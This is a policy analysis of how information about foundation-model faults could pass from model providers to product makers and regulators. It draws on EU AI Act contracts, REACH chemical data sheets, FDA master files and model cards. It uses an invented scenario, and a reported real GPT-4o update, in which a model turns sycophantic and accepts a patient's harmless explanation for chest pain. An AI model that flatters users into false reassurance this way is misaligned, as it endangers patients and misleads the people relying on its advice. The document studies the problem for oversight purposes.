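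Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the maker and its suppliers, which suggests a direct arrangement. Schnurr prefers passing information down the chain because a maker cannot sign a contract with a supplier it cannot identify, and because companies along the chain already have contracts with one another. But Article 25(4) barely addresses what the provider owes the host, so the host would have to secure the information in its own contract. The maker would also wait longer. If the provider and the host each took 14 days to reply, the maker would wait four weeks.

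Schnurr also distinguishes information that a supplier volunteers from information that a customer requests. Notices from the supplier suit updates, since a customer cannot ask about a change it does not know about. Requests suit investigations, in which the customer knows what went wrong and the supplier may not. Schnurr argues that agreements should provide for both. In the invented example of the weekend update, only a notice from the provider could have warned the two makers in time.

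The paper suggests what suppliers might share under each of the Act's requirements, and several of the suggestions apply to the invented fault. To help makers show that a product is accurate, suppliers could describe events that may worsen performance and how performance varies between settings. After a serious incident, they could tell a maker about incidents in other products that use the same model, so the maker of the marking assistant might hear about the chest-pain cases. Schnurr presents these as initial proposals for discussion, and the Act does not spell them out.

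Another proposal, from Schnurr, would let a supplier rule out high-risk uses, for example in its terms of service, and then owe the makers of high-risk products nothing under Article 25(4). The Act contains no such exception for agreements with suppliers. Schnurr worries that the duties could otherwise spread to ordinary digital services whose owners never expected to take part in medicine or education. Some suppliers might stop selling to makers of high-risk products, and patients could lose useful tools. However, a supplier could not rely on the exclusion if it had marketed its product for high-risk uses or had known of and accepted such a use within an existing contract.

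This safeguard would catch a model provider that advertised its work with clinics. But the exclusion could discourage a maker from reporting problems. If the maker of the symptom checker used the model even though the provider's terms prohibited medical use, it would have good reason not to ask about chest pain, since the question would reveal the breach. Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's content, but the paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft. Microsoft hosts and supplies models, so it would have an interest in narrow duties for suppliers.

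Schnurr also wants to limit what makers can ask. A supplier should have to answer only questions that relate to a specific obligation under the Act, but a maker could ask for more if the supplier's product strongly affects the risks. Under this proposal, the maker of the symptom checker could ask the model provider a great deal, because the model writes every answer that a patient reads.

### What a bank and a group of academics found missing

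Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined what the maker of a high-risk product would have to prove. The team included academics in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They imagined a recruitment system that uses another company's model to read CVs and to score and shortlist applicants. They turned the Act's main requirements for such systems into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions.

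The maker could answer many of these questions itself, such as how it chose its test data and which languages the system supports. For others, it would depend on the model provider. These include whether the maker can see the whole calculation behind an applicant's score, including the parts run by another company's software, and whether it has identified events in other companies' systems that could cause errors. The researchers give model updates as an example of such events. With an open model, the maker could check some of this directly, such as which parts of a CV influenced a score. With a closed model, it would have to rely on its own tests and whatever the provider chose to tell it.

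Punzi and colleagues found that integrators receive only high-level information about a model and the origin of its data. They do not receive the detailed description of the training or the reasons for the main design choices, which the Act reserves for authorities. The code of practice largely keeps this division. Yet the integrator must show that the finished product complies. The AI Office could help by publishing template contract terms, as the Act allows, but the researchers report that it had not yet done so.

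These findings come from a legal analysis of a hypothetical system. The researchers do not describe a provider refusing a request for documents, so the analysis cannot show how much a cooperative provider would share. The researchers argue that the authorities' documentation would help integrators assess compliance, although that documentation does not have to list failure modes either.

### How EU chemicals law passes warnings along

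The EU adopted REACH, its main chemicals law, in 2006. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit data on its properties. Larger quantities require more extensive tests. These requirements give suppliers information to pass down the chain.

Suppose a small workshop sprays furniture with a varnish that contains a hazardous solvent. Under Article 31 of REACH, the supplier must give the workshop a free safety data sheet by the time it first delivers the varnish. The sheet has 16 fixed sections, including ones on hazards, first aid, protective equipment and toxicity. The workshop must keep the information for at least ten years after it last uses the varnish and show it to the authorities on request. An inspector can therefore get information about the solvent from the workshop without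 contacting the manufacturer.

If the supplier learns of a new hazard, or of anything that may affect the protective measures, it must revise the sheet without delay and send the new version to every customer it has supplied in the previous 12 months. The workshop does not have to ask for it or place another order.

The American workplace rule on chemical hazards, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces, is less demanding. A supplier has three months to add significant new information to a safety data sheet and can send the revised sheet with its next shipment, so a workshop with plenty of stock could wait a long time for it. A model provider delivers its product again each time a customer's software calls the model, so even under the American rule, customers would get fairly prompt notice.

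For hazardous substances that a company registers in quantities of ten tonnes or more a year, it generally has to prepare exposure scenarios and attach them to the sheet. An exposure scenario describes the conditions under which people can use the substance safely, such as how long they may work with it and what ventilation they need. To write one, the company estimates how much of the substance workers will take in and compares this with the level that should cause no harm:

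risk ratio = estimated exposure / level expected to cause no harm

A ratio below 1 means the conditions control the risk. Suppose the safe level of the solvent is 100 milligrams per cubic metre of air. If workers who spray without ventilation breathe air containing 250 milligrams per cubic metre, the ratio is 2.5. If extraction fans cut this to 40 milligrams, the ratio falls to 0.4, and the scenario will require fans. A workshop that sprays without them must change its practice, get the supplier to cover its conditions or, in most cases, carry out its own assessment.

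Article 33 covers finished objects, such as furniture and bicycles, that contain a substance of very high concern. ECHA's list of these substances has about 250 entries, including some that can cause cancer or harm fertility. If the substance makes up more than 0.1% of an object's weight, the supplier must give business customers enough information to use the object safely, including at least the substance's name. Consumers have to ask for this information, and the supplier must answer within 45 days. In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that the 0.1% threshold applies to each component object, not only to the complete product. The duty therefore covers a listed toxic plasticiser that makes up more than 0.1% of the weight of a bicycle's handlebar grips, even if it makes up less than 0.1% of the weight of the whole bicycle.

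Customers must also send information up the chain. Under Article 34, a customer that discovers a new hazard must tell its supplier, whatever it uses the substance for. It must also report anything that casts doubt on the protective measures in the data sheet for its use. For example, the furniture workshop would have to tell its supplier if workers developed rashes despite wearing the recommended gloves. Distributors must pass such reports further up the chain.

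Article 37 gives a customer the right to tell its supplier in writing how it uses a substance, so that the manufacturer or importer can assess that use. If that company finds that it cannot support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must explain why in writing to both ECHA and the customer. It can also stop selling to the customer. A customer that wants to keep its use secret from the supplier can carry out the assessment itself. Schnurr's proposal for AI would require less of suppliers, because a model provider could exclude high-risk uses without assessing them or giving reasons.

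### What a supplier may keep secret

Chemicals law lets suppliers conceal a substance's identity more readily than its effects. In the EU, a company can ask ECHA for permission to use a less revealing name for certain less hazardous ingredients of a mixture, but it must still disclose the mixture's hazards. The US rule lets a company withhold a chemical's identity or exact concentration as a trade secret, but the company must describe the chemical's properties and effects on the data sheet and disclose there that it has withheld information.

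If a treating clinician decides that there is a medical emergency and needs to know a chemical's identity for treatment, the company must disclose it immediately, even if it is a trade secret. The company can ask for a written explanation and a confidentiality agreement only afterwards, once circumstances permit. Outside an emergency, a health professional can request the information in writing, explain why it is necessary and agree to keep it confidential. A company that refuses must give its reasons in writing within 30 days, and the health professional can then take the matter to OSHA.

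The AI Act protects trade secrets in a model provider's documentation but makes no comparable distinction between how a model is made and what effects it has. With such a distinction, the provider could keep its training methods secret but would have to disclose that the model had become more likely to accept a harmless explanation for chest pain, which would reveal little to a competitor.

The emergency exception is less useful for AI, because a doctor treating a heart attack does not need to know how a developer trained the chatbot that recommended an antacid. The clinic's safety officer, however, needs to know when the faulty version was running, so that staff can call other patients who received its advice. The American procedure for ordinary requests would suit this purpose better, although a 30-day wait for a refusal would be far too long.

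### How often the data sheets are wrong

In an ECHA enforcement project, inspectors in 28 European countries checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets, mostly in 2023, and found that 35% did not comply with the rules, an improvement on earlier inspections. In a pilot project on substances of very high concern in finished objects, 88% of the inspected suppliers whose products contained one had failed to give their customers enough information.

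Inspectors do not necessarily choose companies at random, so these figures may not describe the whole market. A sheet can also break the rules without endangering anyone. But data sheets have had a settled format for years, and standard tests identify many of the hazards they list. Model documentation has neither advantage and will probably omit at least as much.

Inspectors could detect the deficiencies in the safety data sheets because they could check that all 16 sections were there and that the hazards matched the official classification. An authority reading a model provider's documentation has no official classification of models to consult, so it could notice that the licence field was blank but not that the provider had omitted a problem such as sycophancy.

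### Applying the same duties to models

Each of the main duties in REACH has at least a rough counterpart for foundation models, or could have one.

| Duty in chemicals law | Nearest equivalent for models | What the equivalent lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data sheet by the first delivery | Annex XII documentation | Known failure modes and test results |
| Revised sheet to customers of the past 12 months | Duty to keep documentation up to date | Notice to existing customers |
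| Exposure scenarios | List of intended or prohibited uses | The conditions under which a use is safe |
| Answer to a consumer within 45 days | Answer to an integrator within 14 days, under the code | A right for patients and parents to ask |
| Reports of new hazards to the supplier | No general duty on integrators to warn the model provider | The duty itself |
| Right to have a use assessed | Written agreement for high-risk products | An assessment, or reasons for refusing one |

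A duty to warn existing customers would be easier to meet for models than for chemicals. A chemical company may sell a solvent through several distributors and not know who uses it. A model provider has an account for every direct customer and could email them all within minutes. Cloud hosts could forward the message to their own customers.

The comparison is weaker when the product itself changes. A solvent of a given purity does not become more or less toxic over time, and its supplier revises the data sheet because scientists have learned something new. A model provider may also have to revise its sheet because it has replaced the model, as OpenAI would have had to do for each of its five major updates to GPT-4o. The provider would have to write a sheet for every dated version and send it out before redirecting the undated name to that version. Makers that received many sheets might stop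 reading them carefully, so each sheet would have to state clearly what had changed in the model's behaviour.

Hazards are also harder to measure in a model and much harder to combine. For a mixture of chemicals, a maker can often calculate acute toxicity from the data on the ingredients. EU law gives the formula:

100 / *T* = *C*₁ / *T*₁ + *C*₂ / *T*₂ + …

Here *C* is each toxic ingredient's percentage of the mixture, *T* with a number is that ingredient's toxicity, and *T* alone is the toxicity of the whole mixture. Toxicity is roughly the dose that kills half the test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a higher number means a safer product. If an ingredient with a toxicity of 500 makes up 10% of an otherwise harmless mixture, then 100 / *T* = 10 / 500, and *T* is 5,000. The EU requires a warning about acute poisoning if swallowed only for values up to 2,000, so this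 mixture doesn't need one.

Nobody has a formula of this kind for a model, a set of instructions and a filter. In the asthma test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's advice depended on whether it had to choose a letter or could answer freely. A data sheet that gave only one of these results would have misled makers whose products used the other format, so makers would have to test their own products even if the model provider gave them an excellent sheet.

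The harm a model can do also depends on what people use it for. Chemicals law handles a similar problem by separating a substance's hazards, which stay the same everywhere, from people's exposure, which depends on the use. A similar division would work for at least some model faults. If a model agrees more readily with users' mistaken statements, the provider could measure that once. The maker of the symptom checker would then have to work out what this means for a patient with chest pain, and the maker of the marking assistant what it means for a confident pupil. However, some faults appear only in one product, and no provider could list them in advance.

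The most important difference is that REACH requires companies to look for hazards. They must submit a minimum set of data, including test results, for each registered substance. The AI Act requires providers to document the testing they do, but it prescribes no tests of how a general-purpose model advises patients or marks schoolwork. Even an accurate data sheet for OpenAI's over-agreeable GPT-4o update would have contained no test result for sycophancy, because the company had no such test. To get more from supply-chain disclosure, lawmakers would first have to choose a few tests that every provider must run. An obvious choice would be a test of how often the model accepts a user's mistaken statement.

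### What each regulator would learn about the fault

At present, an EU device authority that read the symptom checker's file in the week after the update would find the model's name, its intended uses and some general information about its data. If the provider had revised its documentation promptly and the maker had obtained the new copy, the authority might also see that the model had a new version. It would find nothing about chest pain or the changes to the training. The authority could tell the maker to ask the provider through the code's 14-day procedure, and the provider might give a precise answer if the question was specific.

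An education authority would learn less, because the Annex XII documentation goes to the maker of the marking assistant, not to the school. An inspector visiting the school would find a contract and perhaps a user guide. From December 2027, the authority responsible for AI in schools will be able to demand the maker's file, but a school inspectorate without that role will have to ask that authority for help. These duties also help the two makers only if they sell in the EU. A company that sells only in the United Kingdom or the United States would get the documentation only if the provider chose to share it.

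Under duties like those in REACH, the first maker to notice the fault would have to tell the provider, and the provider would have to revise its data sheet and send it to every customer from the past 12 months. Suppose the maker of the symptom checker ran its chest-pain conversations on the night after the update and saw the model accept the patient's explanation. Once it reported the fault, the maker of the marking assistant would receive a warning too, perhaps before its own software had marked many answers.

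Both regulators could then find the same warning in different companies' files. The device authority would learn when the behaviour had changed and could check whether the maker had added a fixed emergency message. The education authority would learn which weeks' marks to question. Schools already keep safety data sheets for their laboratory chemicals, so an inspector could reasonably expect them to keep a similar document for the software that marks pupils' work.

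## Confidential files that a supplier lodges with the regulator

A supplier is sometimes willing to show a regulator information that it will not show its customers. It can lodge this information in a confidential master file, which product makers can refer to in their own applications without seeing its contents. If the model provider lodged a master file with the FDA, the agency could read the provider's test results while reviewing the symptom-checking assistant, without the assistant's maker seeing them.

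Master files differ from the other documents a regulator might use mainly in who can read them and what they lead to.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The regulator | Usually anyone, at least in summary | The maker may sell the product |
| Model card | The model provider | Anyone | Nothing automatic |
| Supply-chain document | The supplier | The customer, and authorities that can inspect the customer's files | The customer can take precautions |
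| Master file | The supplier | The regulator | The regulator can judge a customer's product better |

### How device master files work

The FDA created device master files because a maker often relies on another company's ingredient, part or factory. The other company may accept a confidential review by the FDA but not want its customer to see its trade secrets. Suppose a chemical company sells a slippery coating to makers of catheters, the thin tubes that doctors pass into blood vessels. Under the procedure in FDA's *Device Master Files*, the two companies and the agency would proceed as follows:

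1. The coating company submits a file with a signed cover letter. The FDA prescribes no contents, but it rejects a file that lacks substance or contains nothing a company could reasonably regard as confidential. This file might describe the coating's formula, how the company makes it and how it performed in laboratory studies.
2. The FDA acknowledges the file and gives it a number. It does not approve the file.
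3. The coating company gives the catheter maker a letter of authorisation, which lets the FDA use the file in reviewing a named device. The letter can restrict this permission. The catheter maker includes the letter in its application.
4. An FDA reviewer consults the file while assessing the catheter. The agency may also inspect the coating company's premises.
5. If the file has a deficiency, the reviewer takes up the details with the coating company or its agent. The catheter maker learns that there is a problem with the file, but not the confidential details. Its application may suffer if the file is incomplete or inaccurate.
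6. When the coating company plans a change, it should warn the catheter maker first and amend the file. Otherwise the maker could end up selling a catheter that differs from the one the FDA approved.
7. Once the FDA has consulted the file and approved the catheter, the coating company cannot withdraw its authorisation.

The fifth step leaves the catheter maker dependent on a supplier it may not be able to hurry. In the most common type of device application, a maker has 180 days to answer the FDA's questions before the agency treats the application as withdrawn. A coating company with little interest in one small customer could use up much of that time.

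Master files are also not completely secret. Freedom of information law lets the public request anything in them that is not a trade secret or confidential commercial information, so a company cannot protect what it has already printed in its catalogue. For devices that need the strictest review, the FDA must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision. The same disclosure rules apply whether the data came from the applicant or a master file.

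### Master files for drugs

Drug companies use a similar system. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a company that makes gel capsules and wants to keep their ingredients secret from the drug company that fills them. The FDA still needs to know what is in the capsule to assess the drug.

The rules on changes are stricter for drugs than for devices. A regulation requires the holder of a drug master file to notify each company that relies on the file of changes that affect that company. The FDA also expects an annual report, and it may close a file if the holder has not sent one for three years. As with devices, the agency neither approves nor rejects the file, and reviews it only in connection with a product.

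The EU divides the master file for a drug's active ingredient into two parts. The drug company receives the first part, which contains what it needs to take responsibility for the ingredient's quality. The supplier shares the second part only with the authorities, because it contains confidential details of how the ingredient is made.

Suppliers of drug ingredients have a strong reason to cooperate, because they sell mainly to drug companies, which cannot get their products approved unless the regulator knows what is in them. A supplier that refused to file would soon lose customers to competitors that filed.

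### What the FDA's advisers found in 2024

In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what it should know about devices that use generative AI. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee recommended that makers describe the models their devices rely on, including limits on the device's inputs and outputs, known or potential failure modes, and whether the model can change. Members thought a standard data sheet or model card could help.

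The committee also wanted evidence of how often a device generates false information, how serious its errors are and whether it gives the same result twice. It acknowledged that a maker might struggle to provide this if the device uses another company's model. In that case, the maker should describe the model's training data as far as possible and find ways to reduce the remaining uncertainty. The less a maker could learn about the model, the more important the committee considered a plan for monitoring the device after sale.

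That advice leaves most of the work to the maker, which would have to think of testing for chest pain without a hint from the provider.

The idea of using a master file had already come up by then. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, had asked the agency in 2024 about a device built on a foundation model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recounts that the FDA suggested in its minutes using the existing master file programme for a model that is a component of someone else's device.

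### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance or draft guidance. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says it is not proposing policy changes or addressing whether it has the legal authority to carry out the ideas.

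Formal policy could be years away. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency developed its policy by deciding individual cases. A provider could lodge a master file without waiting for guidance, because the programme already exists. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz likewise thinks the new discussion paper's suggestions for review before sale fit existing processes, although its ideas for monitoring after sale may need new powers.

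The paper ranks devices by how strongly they direct someone to act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the ranking. The FDA also counts errors in both directions, so a symptom checker that sent everyone to hospital would do badly.

A device would then take a test similar to a doctor's examination. The FDA proposes ten areas for testing, one of which includes whether the device resists giving false reassurance. The symptom checker stops resisting this after the invented update. Where the risk justifies it, the maker would also have to confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as with actors playing patients or by running the device in a clinic without showing anyone its answers. A prospective study would not always be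 necessary. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards.

Under the proposal, a model developer or platform operator could voluntarily submit a Foundation Model Device Master File, which device makers could refer to with permission. Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that one file could support many applications. The file would help reviewers interpret test results, but all this testing would apply to the finished device, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to the paper as quoted by Innolitics.

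The FDA suggests that the file describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, and its known limitations, including how it fails in healthcare. The file should also give the model's results on health benchmarks, broken down by patient group, and describe its safeguards, the provider's commitments to give notice of updates, and the availability of audit logs.

For the hypothetical fault, in which the model has started deferring to patients, the failure modes and update commitments are the most useful parts of the file. A reviewer would learn little about the cause from the architecture. The file could list which logs exist, but the companies would keep the conversations elsewhere.

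Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that lodging a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show independently that their devices are safe and effective. Filing would not entitle a provider to advertise its model as FDA-approved.

The FDA expects providers to draw on their model cards for the file. But a provider that submitted only its published card could break the agency's rule that a master file must contain something confidential. It would have to add unpublished information, such as internal test results, which is what a reviewer most needs.

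### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The advice varied widely. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the commenters.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, drew on feedback from model providers, device manufacturers and healthcare systems for its letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports using the FDA's way of sorting devices as a guide to how much evidence a maker needs, but not as an automatic trigger for stricter review. It also argues that a device does not become riskier just because patients use it, and that the safeguards between the output and a clinical decision matter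 more. Even by this standard the symptom checker is risky, because nobody checks its advice before a patient takes an antacid.

The Chamber wants tests to identify where a device works reliably, where it does not and what remains uncertain. A device maker would find it hard to meet this standard without learning something from its model provider. The Chamber's members that build devices may therefore pressure its members that sell models.

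Hopper Healthcare, a device company, asked the FDA to recognise validated safeguards and supplier controls, according to the headline of its letter on Targeted News Service. Supplier controls are the checks and agreements a maker uses to manage the companies it buys from. If the FDA gave weight to these controls, a maker with a good contract and reliable tests might need less information from a master file.

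Other views come from outside the consultation. AdvaMed, the main lobby group for device companies, argued after the 2024 meeting that the FDA's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Master files are an existing tool, so they should appeal to AdvaMed. CTA (2025), a technology trade association whose members include developers of foundation models, welcomed the FDA's efforts to clarify what it expects from makers of AI devices, but this does not commit any developer to lodging a file.

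A master file would only partly satisfy the healthcare providers in Vaidya's report, who want technology companies to be accountable for these devices. The FDA would learn more about the model, but the providers would not, and legal responsibility for the device would stay with its manufacturer.

Some patient advocates are more concerned about products that never reach the FDA. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive in September that he wanted more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. A master file would do little for people who ask a general chatbot about chest pain, because no company would submit an FDA application that refers to the file.

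### Why a provider would file

The FDA asks what would make a voluntary file useful when model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" information. Convenience is one possible incentive. If 30 device makers each sent a model developer 50 questions, the developer would have to write 1,500 answers and sign 30 confidentiality agreements. With a master file, it could write the answers once and send each device maker a one-page letter.

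Filing could also help a provider win customers. Innolitics expects that some providers could stand out by supplying the information that device makers need for FDA review. A maker choosing between two equally good models would have reason to pick the one with a file, particularly if the FDA had already consulted that file for another device.

But filing has drawbacks that a provider with few medical customers may not want to accept. The FDA may inspect a master file holder's operations when it reviews a customer's device, even if the holder is a component maker exempt from the quality rules. The provider would also be giving a government agency a written record of its model's failures, which lawyers for injured patients would want to see.

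Suppliers have left the medical market over this kind of risk before. In the 1990s patients sued the chemical company DuPont over jaw implants that another company made with DuPont's Teflon. DuPont supplied only a small amount of material for each implant, but it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protects many suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits. The law does not cover a company that supplies a language model for a symptom checker.

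The FDA could also press providers by refusing to authorise devices whose makers know too little about the model. This would work best if at least one good model had a file. If none did, makers would stay out of the regulated market, where "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," as the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive.

A third party, such as a testing company, might also be able to file, because the FDA accepts master files that contain laboratory or clinical study data. The company could perhaps lodge its own results for a popular model and charge device makers for permission to refer to them. It would not know about the provider's changes to the training, but it could run thousands of medical conversations on every dated version.

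### Managing a risk the maker may not read about

A master file gives information to the reviewer but not to the maker, who has to design the safeguards. Suppose the model provider recorded in its file that the model tends to agree when users attribute serious symptoms to harmless causes. The FDA reviewer would read this, but the maker of the symptom checker would not, even though the maker could add an emergency message the same afternoon.

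The reviewer could still act on the confidential file by asking the device maker to test conversations in which patients dismiss their chest pain. The maker would find the fault, and would probably guess why the reviewer had asked. But this is a clumsy way to pass on a warning, because the reviewer has to notice one line in a long technical file and see what it means for a particular product. The warning would also come months after the maker had designed the device.

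A catheter maker can usually manage without the confidential details of the coating it buys. It needs to know that the coating is safe at body temperature and how long it lasts, and the supplier can tell it both without revealing the formula. A foundation model's failure modes are more like the coating's temperature limit than its formula, because a device maker that doesn't know about them may use the model in the conditions where it fails.

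The EU's divided drug file offers a way round this. A model provider could give makers an open part that lists the model's known failure modes and their triggers, its guardrails and the date of each update. A restricted part, which only the FDA would see, would contain the architecture, the training data and the full test results. Chemicals law similarly lets a company keep a substance's identity secret but not its effects. Providers would object to some of the open part, since a list of triggers could help people misuse the model. They could leave out such triggers and still disclose the model's tendency to agree with a patient about indigestion, which would hardly help anyone misuse it.

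A maker can also design the device so that the model's hidden faults do less damage. UpDoc sells software that follows up with patients between visits. Innolitics describes the version that the FDA cleared in December 2025 as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", which means that a language model talks to the patient while fixed rules determine the medical decision. (The health department apparently does not count this as a generative AI device, since it told MedTech Dive that the FDA had yet to authorise one.) A symptom checker built this way would send anyone who mentioned chest pain to emergency care, even if the model agreed that it was indigestion. The model could still cause harm if it failed to pass on the mention of chest pain to the part of the software that applies the rules.

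### Keeping the file current

The FDA sets no fixed schedule for updating a device master file. The holder amends the file when something changes, and the agency acknowledges the amendment. If the model provider amended its file on the Monday after the hypothetical update, the FDA might not read the new pages until it received another device application that referred to them. Meanwhile, patients would be using a symptom checker that the FDA had reviewed using the old pages.

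Notice to the makers would therefore matter more than notice to the FDA. The agency already tells file holders to warn customers before a change, and the discussion paper asks providers to include their notification commitments in the file. The paper does not specify how much warning providers should give. A maker might need several weeks to test a new model with realistic patient conversations.

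The FDA asks how makers should detect another company's updates, and it also mentions several options for controlling changes. According to Arnold & Porter, these range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. One option in between is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes expected changes and how it will test them, and the FDA agrees to them in advance. This works well for changes the maker controls. For an unannounced update, the plan could at most commit the maker to test the model regularly and return to the previous version if the results got worse.

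Innolitics proposed a nightly test of this kind to the FDA in 2024, to detect when a cloud company changes the model without notice. The test would protect patients even if the provider forgot to amend its file or did not realise that the update had made the model more agreeable.

A provider could narrow the problem by limiting its letter of authorisation to one dated version of the model. The maker would then have to use that version, and changing to another would require a new letter and another review of the device. But the rule against withdrawing authorisation protects only the FDA's use of the file and does not oblige the provider to keep the old version running. Once the provider retired it, the maker could no longer use the model, even though the letter would still be valid.

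The FDA could make amendments more useful by sending them straight to the staff responsible for each device that relies on the file. It knows which devices these are because each application contains a letter of authorisation. Staff would have to read the amendments, and the provider of a popular model might file several a year, so the FDA would need providers to summarise changes in the model's behaviour on the first page.

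### Whether an education authority could use one

A school inspectorate could not use the FDA's copy of a master file. In its letter, the provider permits the FDA to use the file for a particular medical device, and US law severely limits the agency's ability to share trade secrets outside the health department. The inspectorate could ask the provider for the same information, but the provider would not have to agree.

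A master file is also useful only when someone applies for approval, so it would not help an authority that has no approval process. The FDA opens the file because a manufacturer has applied for permission to sell a product, and the provider cooperates because its customer needs that permission. When a school buys the marking assistant, nobody applies to Ofsted, so no reviewer would read the file and no sale would depend on it.

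Ofqual comes closer, because it can demand evidence that examination boards' marks are reliable. If several boards wanted to use marking software built on the same model, Ofqual could invite the provider to lodge one confidential file and let each board refer to it. Some American states review textbooks and other teaching materials before schools buy them with state money, and could ask for a file on marking software during that review.

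Before accepting such a file, an education authority would need someone who could understand it, a secure place to keep it, and a legal basis for refusing freedom of information requests for it. If the file were divided into open and confidential parts, the open part would be more useful to the authority for a fault in ordinary classroom marking. Teachers could also read that part and act on it without waiting for an inspector.

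## Published model cards and what they leave out

A school inspectorate can read a published model card as easily as the FDA can, without legal power over the provider, a confidentiality agreement or a reason for asking. But the provider chooses most of what the card contains, and many of the tests in the longest cards concern dangers that have little to do with clinics or classrooms.

### From two pages to more than 300

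Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They intended it to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine sections, which cover basic facts about the model, its purpose, its performance and the measures used, its training and test data, and ethical concerns and other warnings. The "factors" section names things that may affect performance, such as a person's age or the type of camera.

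Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, and hoped model cards would help regulators decide what to ask about a model. They wrote two sample cards, one for software that detects smiles in photographs and one for software that detects abusive comments. A buyer of the smile detector could use its card to look up how often it was wrong about older men.

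A foundation model has no single task to measure, so its provider has to choose among thousands of possible tests. Many providers now publish longer documents called system cards, which also describe the safeguards around a model and the evidence behind the decision to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a detailed review whose author admits to skipping parts. Twelve weeks later, Anthropic published another for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Few sector regulators could keep up with even one provider at this rate.

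Google has stayed closer to the original idea. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated each model.

### What state laws require

For years, American providers published model cards voluntarily. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, and in April 2025 a spokesperson still called the card "forthcoming" (Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025)). When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Meta's card for Llama 4 was similarly short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. OpenAI sold GPT-4.1 to software developers,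 so they were building products on a model without a system card.

Two states have since made some publication compulsory. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). The New York law borrows California's wording for its transparency reports (Pozza, Scott and White, *The RAISE Act*, 2026). Both laws cover frontier models, which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a product is built on a smaller model, there may be no compulsory report on that model.

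A developer must publish its report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the required contents, which include the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of how it assessed catastrophic risks. It can include all of this in a system card.

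The device regulator would learn from these items whether the provider intended its model for medical advice, and whom to write to. The education regulator would learn that the model supports Polish, but not whether it marks Polish pupils' answers as accurately as English ones. Neither would learn how readily the model agrees with users. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Harm to patients in different towns who stay at home with chest pain would not meet this definition.

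The provider could also argue that the weekend update was too small to count as a substantial modification. If so, it would not have to publish anything new.

The federal government may still weaken these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act three months after the order.

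### What three providers' cards would tell a regulator

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. The table compares the card's contents with the seven kinds of information a health or education regulator needs.

| Information | For a health regulator | For an education regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and triggers | A test in which a patient's opinion shifts the model's answers | Nothing on tutoring or marking |
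| Evaluation methods and results | Scores on four versions of a health benchmark, and simulated conversations about mental health | Tests of unsafe content for users under 18 |
| Results by subgroup and language | None | None |
| Safeguards | Protections in conversations about self-harm | Stricter limits for users under 18 |
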